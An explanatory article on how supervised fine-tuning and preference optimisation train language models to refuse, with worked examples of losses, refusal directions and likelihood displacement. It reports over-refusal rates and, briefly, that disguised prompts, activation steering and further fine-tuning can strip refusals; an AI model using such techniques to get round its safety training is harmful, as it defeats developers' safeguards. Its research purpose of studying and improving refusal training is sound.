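# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as ways of teaching language models to refuse

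## How a language model is trained to refuse

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers do this mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model example refusals and train it to reproduce them. In preference optimisation, they give it two responses to the same request, typically a refusal and a harmful answer, and train it to favour the refusal. Many chat models go through both. Both methods act on the text the model produces, and researchers disagree about what they do to the computation behind that text. They also disagree about how well the refusals hold up when someone trains the model further or words a request in an unexpected way.

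### From a request to the first token of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares the request "Design a bomb" with "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs". No single word makes the first request harmful, since "design" and "bomb" can each appear in a harmless request. A model therefore has to use the combination of words to tell the three requests apart.

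Software first splits the request into tokens and adds a chat template, a few marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then turns each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token at a given point in the computation. In a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this list is several thousand numbers long. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds the outputs of two components to a hidden state. The first is an attention component, which brings in information from the token itself and those before it, and the second is a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Attention lets the hidden state at "bomb" take in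 information from "design", and the hidden state at the last marker of the template take in information from both.

That last marker matters a good deal, because the model computes the first token of its response from the hidden state there. After the final layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The vocabulary is large: the Apertus models, a Swiss family which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe, have 131,072 text tokens. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that all the results are positive and add up to one. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and invented numbers, the first position of the response to "Design a bomb" might look like this:

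| First token | Logit before refusal training | Probability before | Logit after refusal training | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help with that") | 1 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.84 |
| "Sure" | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.11 |
| "The" | 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.04 |

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all that came before. A refusal is unlikely after "Sure", as is a harmful answer after "I can't". The idea of shallow alignment, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, starts from this observation. It also gives researchers a way to measure refusal that takes little compute. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores refusal by comparing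 the probability of typical refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", with that of all other tokens at the first position. The measure is rough, because "I" can begin "I'd be glad to" as well as "I can't".

Some training methods also need to measure how far the probabilities have moved. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each new probability to the old one, weighted by the new probabilities. For the table above it is 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.09) + 0.11 × ln(0.11/0.67) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.24), or about 1.6. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

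### The order of training

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model hardly ever refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports near-zero refusal at this stage and reliable refusal after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The same tuning also made the models refuse harmless prompts more often.

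Instruction tuning is largely supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are mostly ordinary requests with good answers, plus a small share of harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both come next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if the scores come from a reward model, a second model fitted to people's rankings of answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other.

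Preference pairs can be hard to obtain. *How I Aligned Your Model* used on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model had already been through SFT and never produced the harmful answer that a pair needed. More effective SFT therefore leaves fewer on-policy pairs for preference optimisation.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and two shorter stages on selected text, the Instruct models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts (5%) and about 27,000 of the 260,000 DPO prompts (10%). On the developers' safety benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter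 Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning, so SFT produced nearly all of its safety performance. Many of the DPO pairs contrast a large model's response with a small model's, so a "safety pair" need not contain a refusal and a harmful answer.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in 2026. Only about 16,000 of its 3.7 million text examples for SFT, or 0.4%, are refusal-style safety data. After SFT come reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then DPO, and for the 8-billion-parameter model a short final stage that trains it towards a published charter of values. Xu and colleagues tracked refusals on a set of benign prompts chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after SFT and 81.5% after the final stage. Most of the rise came during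 DPO, although the judge in that stage scored responses only for helpfulness. The developers warn that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, and they report the trend rather than an absolute rate. But the prompts were the same before and after, so this does not explain the rise.

Every stage of the pipelines changes both the data and the training objective, so they can't show whether SFT teaches refusal in one family and DPO in the other. To separate the effects of data and objective, researchers train copies of one model on matched data. This is expensive, so most of the controlled evidence concerns open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

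### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to give the help requested. The simplest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues do this, but also use a second model to classify each response as safe or unsafe, because a response may contain no such phrase and still be useless to the person asking. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automatic judges' scores for 1,361 responses with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while their own grader overstated it by 0.01.

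Papers on refusal training often report two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

An ASR also depends heavily on how responses are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used one type of disguised prompt to put 50 requests to each of three models. The ASR was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. Many of one model's responses had merely restated the request. The number of attempts also matters, because researchers often count a request as a success if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance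 of success, 90 attempts bring the rate to about 60%. It is therefore safest to compare ASRs within one study.

An attack success rate below 100% does not prove that a model has learnt to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no refusal training, scored 55.5% and 65.5% on two sets of harmful prompts, presumably because base models often fail to answer the question. The useful comparison is between the same model's rates before and after training.

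Four benchmarks supply most of the prompts:

- StrongREJECT contains 313 forbidden requests in six categories, such as violence and disinformation, each with an answer that one can check. Its grader gives a refusal zero. Otherwise it averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is, so that 0.5 and 1 make 0.75.
- WildJailbreak tests harmful requests in disguise. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem use 2,000 of them as a test of prompts unlike those in training. For Olmo 3 they would be less of a surprise, since its SFT data include some 50,000 prompts from the same collection.
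- HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 330 plainly worded harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that they took from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

### The refusal direction

To measure refusal inside the model rather than in text, researchers most often compute a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden state on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones, taken at one layer and one token position.

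Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 5) and (5, 7), which average (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and its length, by Pythagoras, is 5, which is the separation between the two groups. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the hidden state (4, 5) lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction, closer to the harmful average, at 7.8, than to the harmless average, at 2.8.

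Real calculations differ only in size. Arditi and colleagues average over 128 prompts of each kind, repeat the calculation for every layer and every template token after the request, and keep the candidate that most affects refusals when added to or removed from the hidden states. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind and only the last token. Hidden states grow as they pass through the network, roughly a hundredfold in the smaller Apertus model, so comparing lengths between layers or models requires care. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem therefore divide the difference by the average length of the hidden states at each layer.

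The refusal direction is a measurement that researchers make after training. Nothing in SFT or the usual forms of preference optimisation specifies such a direction or sets its length. The hidden states for any two groups of prompts have a difference in means, so researchers can compute one even for a base model that never refuses. To connect the direction to refusal, they change the hidden states along it and see whether refusals appear or disappear. Even with this experiment, the choice of token matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) takes the difference at the end of the user's instruction and treats the result as a direction for harmfulness. Pushing hidden states along this direction also produced refusals, but in a purpose-built test it had the opposite effect to the refusal direction.

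### What it means for a refusal to last

Writers call refusals "robust" or "durable" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Xu and colleagues report that the smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of those that people had written to get around its training. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and only the wording of the requests changed.

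In a second sense, a refusal lasts if it survives changes to the model's internal activations, which include its hidden states. The experimenter leaves the prompt unchanged and shifts the hidden states while the model is running. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem shift them along the refusal direction, both towards refusal and away from it, and record how the ASR changes. This test requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

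Retention is the amount of refusal behaviour that remains after further training. That training may be hostile, and Xu and colleagues assume that people can train refusals out of an open model after its release. It may also be benign fine-tuning on ordinary data with nothing harmful in it, or the developer's own next stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measures the last case. Two copies of a model received a final 500 million tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety text, followed by the same SFT and DPO. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection about the quality of answers. Refusal fell during the DPO stage, although DPO had made Apertus refuse far more. It fell less in the copy trained on safety text, even though that copy had not been uniformly ahead after SFT.

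## What each objective does to the probability of refusing

Training changes a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, and the formula for the loss determines which responses become more probable. As an example, a model has just read a harmful request and has three possible first tokens: "refuse", which begins a refusal and has probability 0.2; "comply", which begins a harmful answer and has probability 0.6; and "other", which begins something else, such as a question to the user, and has probability 0.2. The numbers are invented and a single token stands for a whole response, but the formulas are the ones developers use.

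### Supervised fine-tuning

For each training example, the SFT loss is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of the example response, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token, given the request and the tokens before it. If the example response is "refuse" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to refuse.

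A training step pushes each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating the loss shows that the push is one minus the token's probability for the token in the training example, and minus the token's probability for every other token. Here, the pushes are +0.8 for "refuse", −0.6 for "comply" and −0.2 for "other". Adding them to the logits would raise the probability of "refuse" from 0.2 to 0.47, and lower "comply" from 0.6 to 0.35 and "other" from 0.2 to 0.17.

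SFT pushes "refuse" up most strongly when refusals are rare, so it is a good way to introduce a behaviour the model hardly ever shows. It pushes "comply" down more than "other" only because "comply" was more probable; the loss does not mark it as harmful. If "other" had started at 0.6, it would have fallen most.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in a collection of dialogues, and found that the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together. This could not happen in the three-token example, because "refuse" and "comply" compete for the same position. But whole responses share vocabulary and style, so a model that learns to write one reply in a dialogue also becomes more likely to write a similar, worse one. The effect is probably weaker for a refusal and a harmful answer, which have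 less in common than two ordinary replies.

Training a model to refuse one request can also make it more likely to refuse others, because the same weights process all of them. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, analyse this effect for the first token of a response. The change at another prompt depends on how training pushes the logits at the training prompt and on how similarly the two prompts' logits respond to changes in the weights. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probability of refusing an ordinary request, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training. Developers who use only SFT have to correct this by adding examples in which the model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

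### RLHF and its KL penalty

RLHF starts from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard formulation, in which each response *y* to a request has a reward *r*(*y*), and people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two rewards are equal, σ(0) = 0.5 and each response is equally likely to be chosen. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a request would not change these probabilities.

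The language model then trains to maximise

average of *r*(*y*) − β × KL(*p* ‖ *q*),

where *p* is the model in training and *q* is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The average runs over responses that *p* itself produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the price of moving away from *q*.

One can solve this problem on paper. The KL divergence is itself an average over *p*'s responses, of ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)), so the objective is the average of *r*(*y*) − β ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)). Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average of

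ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) − *r*(*y*)/β = ln[*p*(*y*) / (*q*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β))].

The expression *q*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all responses. Let Z, the normalising constant, be what it does add up to. Dividing by Z inside the logarithm and subtracting ln Z outside leaves the total the same. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between *p* and *q* × exp(*r*/β)/Z, minus ln Z. Z does not depend on *p*, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore

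*p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z.

Suppose that the rewards in the example are +1 for "refuse", −1 for "comply" and 0 for "other". With β = 1, Z is 0.96 and the best probabilities are 0.56 for "refuse", 0.23 for "comply" and 0.21 for "other". With β = 0.5 they are 0.84, 0.05 and 0.11, and with β = 0.1 the model refuses more than 99.9% of the time. For a real model, Z can't be computed because it is a sum over every possible text. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error, using responses sampled from the model.

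### From RLHF to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sampling by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + β ln Z.

Any language model thus defines a reward when paired with a reference model. The first term of that reward is the implicit reward. With β = 1 and the best probabilities above, the implicit rewards of "refuse" and "comply" are 1.04 and −0.96. Both differ from the true rewards by the same small amount, β ln Z, so the gap between them is exactly 2, the same as the gap between the true rewards.

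The Bradley–Terry model uses only that gap. When one substitutes the expression for *r* into σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), the term β ln Z appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it cancels. For a pair with a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, the DPO loss is

−ln σ(*m*), where *m* = β ln(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)) − β ln(*p*(*l*)/*q*(*l*)).

The number *m* is the margin. Computing it takes only four probabilities.

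DPO's push on the logits equals β × σ(−*m*) multiplied by the SFT push for the preferred response minus the SFT push for the rejected one. In the example these two pushes are (+0.8, −0.6, −0.2) and (−0.2, +0.4, −0.2), so the difference is (+1, −1, 0). At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so *m* is zero and σ(−*m*) is 0.5. With β = 0.1 the push is (+0.05, −0.05, 0). Adding it to the logits would give probabilities of 0.214, 0.582 and 0.204. The direction of the push matters more than its small size, since developers choose the learning rate separately for each method. DPO pushes the harmful answer down because the pair marks it as rejected, and it does not change the logit of "other".

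As the margin grows, σ(−*m*) shrinks, so pairs that the model already ranks well have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO update's push towards chosen responses from its push away from rejected ones, and suggests that the push away contributes to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar data.

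The rejected response can be a refusal instead of a harmful answer. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of preference data for harmless requests. In ordinary preference data, both responses are helpful and one is better. In compliance–refusal data, the rejected response is a refusal. With compliance–refusal data, DPO can directly lower the probability of unwanted refusals, while SFT can only give examples of answering.

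### Likelihood displacement

If the probabilities of "refuse" and "comply" both halve, to 0.1 and 0.3, and "other" rises to 0.6, the SFT loss goes from 1.61 to 2.30. The DPO loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69, because both ratios in the margin fall by the same factor. If "comply" fell a little further, the DPO loss would improve even though the model would be half as likely to refuse as before.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to responses with the opposite meaning. Displacement can be benign for refusals because there are many ways to decline, and a model can shift probability from one wording to another.

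The first DPO step in the three-token example raised the probability of refusing, and so would every later step on that pair. Displacement depends on the logits sharing a hidden state, which the example leaves out. In a real model, each token's logit is the dot product of that token's own vector with the hidden state (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), so changing the hidden state moves all the logits together.

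Suppose that "No" has the vector (1, 1), "Never" has (1, 2) and "Yes" has (−1, −1), that their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that a pair prefers "No" to "Never". DPO moves the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (0, −1). This changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. "No" is now about eight times as probable as "Never", up from three times, so the loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has dropped from 0.6 to 0.28, and that of "Yes" has risen from 0.2 to 0.69. Both refusals lose probability because the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share and leaves a direction that points away from both.

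Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For single-token responses, the preferred token's probability falls further the larger the dot product of its vector with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two. They also observed the effect in real models trained on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

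They then used DPO to teach refusal. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model wrote two responses, and a judge preferred refusals to answers. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Both models had already had safety training, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, as in the "No" and "Never" example, and a second model had to choose between them. Preference data built from a model's own responses to harmful requests therefore need a filter. The multilingual study described earlier in effect had one, since every pair it formed included a harmful answer.

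Two later experiments found falling probabilities on other kinds of data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both good and bad programs gradually declined under DPO, while SFT kept those of the good ones stable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses can decline in Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, when it is trained on dialogues. Some of the lost probability goes to whichever response was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as draining probability from every response except the most likely one. If a model tends to comply, DPO could lower the probability of one harmful answer and leave another harmful answer as the most likely response.

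The loss does little to prevent any of this. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker version of the RLHF objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. A response with old probability *q* contributes *q* × *t* ln *t* to the penalty, where *t* is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This contribution is lowest when *t* is 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than 1. When a response loses probability, other responses must gain it. The full objective penalises those gains, but the weaker version ignores them for responses outside the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best solution cuts every response in the dataset to 0.37 of its old probability or less. In the three-token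 example, "refuse" would end at 0.07 or below. This result describes the optimum of the weaker objective, so it does not predict how far a particular training run will lower these probabilities.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that displacement can also be useful. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, lowering the probability of both can help a model reach a better response that the data never contained. This depends on the model generalising correctly from the pairs; otherwise, they find, DPO can just as well raise the probability of a worse response. A carefully written refusal is usually close to what the developer wants, so there is less to gain from moving away from it.

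### ORPO and other ways to keep the refusal likely

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss back. ORPO does this from the start. Hong and colleagues define the odds of a response as *p*/(1 − *p*), where for a longer response *p* is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The ORPO loss is

−ln *p*(*w*) − λ ln σ(ln[odds(*w*)/odds(*l*)]),

with the SFT term also averaged over tokens. The first term is SFT on the preferred response. The second falls as the odds of the preferred response grow relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. There is no reference model, and training takes one stage instead of two.

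In the example, the odds are 0.25 for "refuse" and 1.5 for "comply". With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.95 = 1.80. The push on the logits is (+0.93, −0.75, −0.18), which is close to the SFT push but pushes "comply" down harder. Halving both probabilities raises the loss to 2.46, even though the preference term falls from 1.95 to 1.58, so the SFT term keeps the probability of refusing from falling.

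Adding an SFT term to DPO works in a similar way, and it prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. They also scored each pair by how similar its responses were, with higher scores meaning more similar. To get the score, they summed the hidden states along each response, took the dot product of the two sums, and subtracted the dot product of the preferred response's sum with itself. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. DPO on refusals and answers collected from a range of other models caused no displacement, which also suggests that the drop in refusals came from the original pairs.

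More recently, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traced displacement to the cancelled constant Z. Without Z, the DPO loss does not depend on the probabilities of responses outside the pair. The paper adds a penalty to keep the pair's total probability constant. The penalty is λ times the squared logarithm of the ratio of the pair's new total probability to its old one, with length-adjusted probabilities for real responses. Halving both probabilities in the example cuts the total from 0.8 to 0.4 and gives a penalty of 0.48λ. Moving probability from "comply" to "refuse" leaves the total unchanged, so the penalty is zero. The penalty reduced displacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

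In their measurements of DPO, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, while the worst-affected token in a response typically lost about 10. One or two words can therefore make a preferred response thousands of times less probable. A large fall in the probability of one particular refusal text is weak evidence that the model refuses less, and finding out requires generating responses from the model.

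*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) finds little decline in the probability of preferred responses under a version of DPO with an SFT term, though it did not test the same set-up without that term. It also cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none reliably beat the original. It is therefore worth checking a developer's exact loss and data before assuming displacement has occurred.

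### Responses from a fixed dataset and from the model itself

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. In the example, no pair contains "other", so the training data provide no evidence about it, however probable it becomes. RLHF keeps sampling from the model as the model changes, so if "other" becomes more common, it appears in more samples and the reward model scores it.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on a response's logit is the response's probability times the difference you get from its reward minus the average reward. The rewards used above give an average reward of −0.4, and the first pushes compare as follows.

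| Method | "Refuse" | "Comply" | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | +0.93 | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| RLHF, average over samples | +0.28 | −0.36 | +0.08 |

Only RLHF changes the probability of "other" according to its reward. Here the probability rises slightly because the reward of 0 is above average. It would fall if the reward model scored evasive or meaningless replies at −2. RLHF therefore depends on a reward model that scores unexpected responses sensibly, but the comparisons used to fit that model may not have covered them.

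RLHF only weakly reinforces responses that the model rarely samples. If the model refused only once in a thousand attempts, the average RLHF push on "refuse" would be about 0.002, compared with 0.999 for SFT. This is one reason to teach refusals by example first and reinforce them afterwards.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best model only if the dataset covers every response that any candidate model might give, while RLHF needs coverage only of responses from models that stay near the reference model. They also built a hybrid that applies DPO to fixed pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the model. It did better than DPO at summarising posts and stayed closer to the reference model.

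"On-policy" can mislead, because developers also use the word for pairs that they sample once, before DPO begins. Razin and colleagues used such pairs, and refusals still collapsed. The pairs contained only what the model wrote before DPO, so they did not reflect its later shift towards complying.

### What the reference model holds in place

In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far the model's outputs drift from the reference model on the training prompts. Halving the probabilities of "refuse" and "comply" produces a KL divergence of 0.38, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the objective by 0.038. DPO is derived from the same objective, but halving both probabilities does not change the DPO loss. Song and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO can drift without limit from its reference model on responses the dataset does not cover, even though the reference model appears in the loss.

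The penalty does not specifically protect refusals either. It is averaged over the new model's responses, so a response that the model no longer writes contributes nothing to it. If the model stopped refusing altogether and the other two responses shared the probability in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25, the KL divergence would be only 0.22, less than in the halving case. In RLHF, the reward therefore has to keep the model refusing. The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. With β = 1, the best model in the example still complied 23% of the time because the reference model had complied 60% of the time.

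The penalty applies only during the training stage that uses it. If someone later fine-tunes the model on other data, the loss has no such term unless they add one. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods, one of which adds such a term.

In DPO the reference model mainly sets the zero point of the margin. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO counts a pair as correct if the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one more than the reference model did. After the first DPO step in the example, "refuse" had a probability of 0.214 and "comply" 0.582. The margin was slightly above zero, so the logged accuracy on this pair would be 100%, even though the model was still almost three times as likely to comply as to refuse.

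### Perfect training metrics and no refusals

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO to a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the second attempt, on the first generation of the model, the researchers paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model had given, and set β to 0.1. By the end of the longer run, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

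The average implicit reward of the preferred refusals had risen by 0.85, so this was not likelihood displacement. Dividing by β gives a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, which makes a typical refusal text about 5,000 times as probable as before. The rejected answers had become about one-sixth as probable.

The length of a response explains this. A specific refusal of 40 tokens may start with a tiny probability, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If a gain of 8.5 spreads evenly over the 40 tokens, each becomes only about 1.24 times as probable. A first token that began at 0.02 would reach 0.025, so the model would still almost always begin with something else. Menezes and colleagues likewise conclude that the margin compares two given texts, whereas behaviour depends largely on the first token the model generates. They add that the model had a strong tendency to comply and that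 the dataset was small.

A score of 0 out of 16 does not rule out a low refusal rate, since a model that refused one request in ten would get that score nearly a fifth of the time. The run also lasted only 153 steps and used a low learning rate, so it does not show that DPO could never have worked. But a third attempt, which trained the second generation of the model on about 28,000 pairs from other sources, also failed. The team then used SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful and general examples, after which the model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from about 1–3%. The data changed along with the objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

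## Why neither objective constrains hidden states

In their usual forms, SFT, RLHF, DPO and ORPO place no explicit geometric constraint on how a model represents harmful requests. Such a constraint could be a term in the training objective that grows whenever the hidden states of a harmful and a harmless prompt come closer than a set distance. A few methods, such as *RefusalGuard* (2026), do act on hidden states directly.

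### The losses depend only on probabilities

In all four methods, the loss depends on the network only through the probabilities it assigns to responses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) write out the SFT and DPO losses for refusals side by side in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, and neither formula includes hidden states.

Two networks that give the same probability to every response therefore have the same loss on any dataset, provided they share a reference model where the method uses one. This is true even if one network keeps harmful and harmless prompts much further apart in its hidden states than the other does.

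### Changing an attention head without changing its output

Such pairs of networks are easy to construct. An attention head first multiplies each token's hidden state by a value matrix V to get that token's value vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix O and adds the result to the current token's hidden state.

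Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, exactly undoes its effect. If we replace V with MV and O with OM⁻¹, every value vector is multiplied by M. The weights in the average come from other matrices and stay the same, so the average is also multiplied by M. The new output matrix cancels this change, because OM⁻¹ × M × average = O × average. The head therefore adds what it added before, and all later hidden states and probabilities are unchanged, apart from rounding.

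Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and 1.41 apart. Let M turn (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + 3*y*, *y*). The value vectors become (1, 0) and (3, 1), which are 2.24 apart at an angle of 18 degrees. If the head weights both tokens equally, the average changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0.5), and M⁻¹, which subtracts 3*y* from the first coordinate, turns it back into (0.5, 0.5). If M instead multiplied everything by 100, the value vectors for harmful and harmless prompts would be 100 times further apart, but the model would refuse the same requests.

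If value vectors have 128 entries, M has 16,384, and almost any choice of them works. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this change among the known symmetries of transformers, the changes to weights that leave a network's function intact. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that near typical weights, an attention layer has only one other kind of symmetry, a similar change to the matrices that determine the attention weights. Engineers already use the symmetry of the value vectors to compress models. *DartQuant* (2025), a method for storing a model with fewer bits per number, includes a step that rotates the value vectors and undoes the rotation in the output matrix.

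### Hidden states between layers have less freedom

Value vectors exist only inside an attention head. Researchers usually compute refusal directions from the hidden states that pass between layers, and normalisation limits how those can be transformed. Many current models apply RMSNorm before each attention component and MLP, which divides the hidden state by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries). An arbitrary matrix M would change the root mean square by a different factor for each token, and no fixed matrix could undo that afterwards.

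Rotating a vector does not change its root mean square. *SliceGPT* (2024) states the resulting theorem that one can rotate the hidden states throughout an RMSNorm model without changing its outputs, provided one adjusts the neighbouring matrices to match. The rotation changes the coordinates of the refusal direction but not the distances and angles between hidden states.

Both objectives also leave the overall scale of the hidden states free. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm gives the same result for a vector and any positive multiple of it. Doubling the token vectors at the input and everything that the attention components and MLPs add would therefore make every hidden state twice as long, and put harmful and harmless prompts twice as far apart, without changing the outputs.

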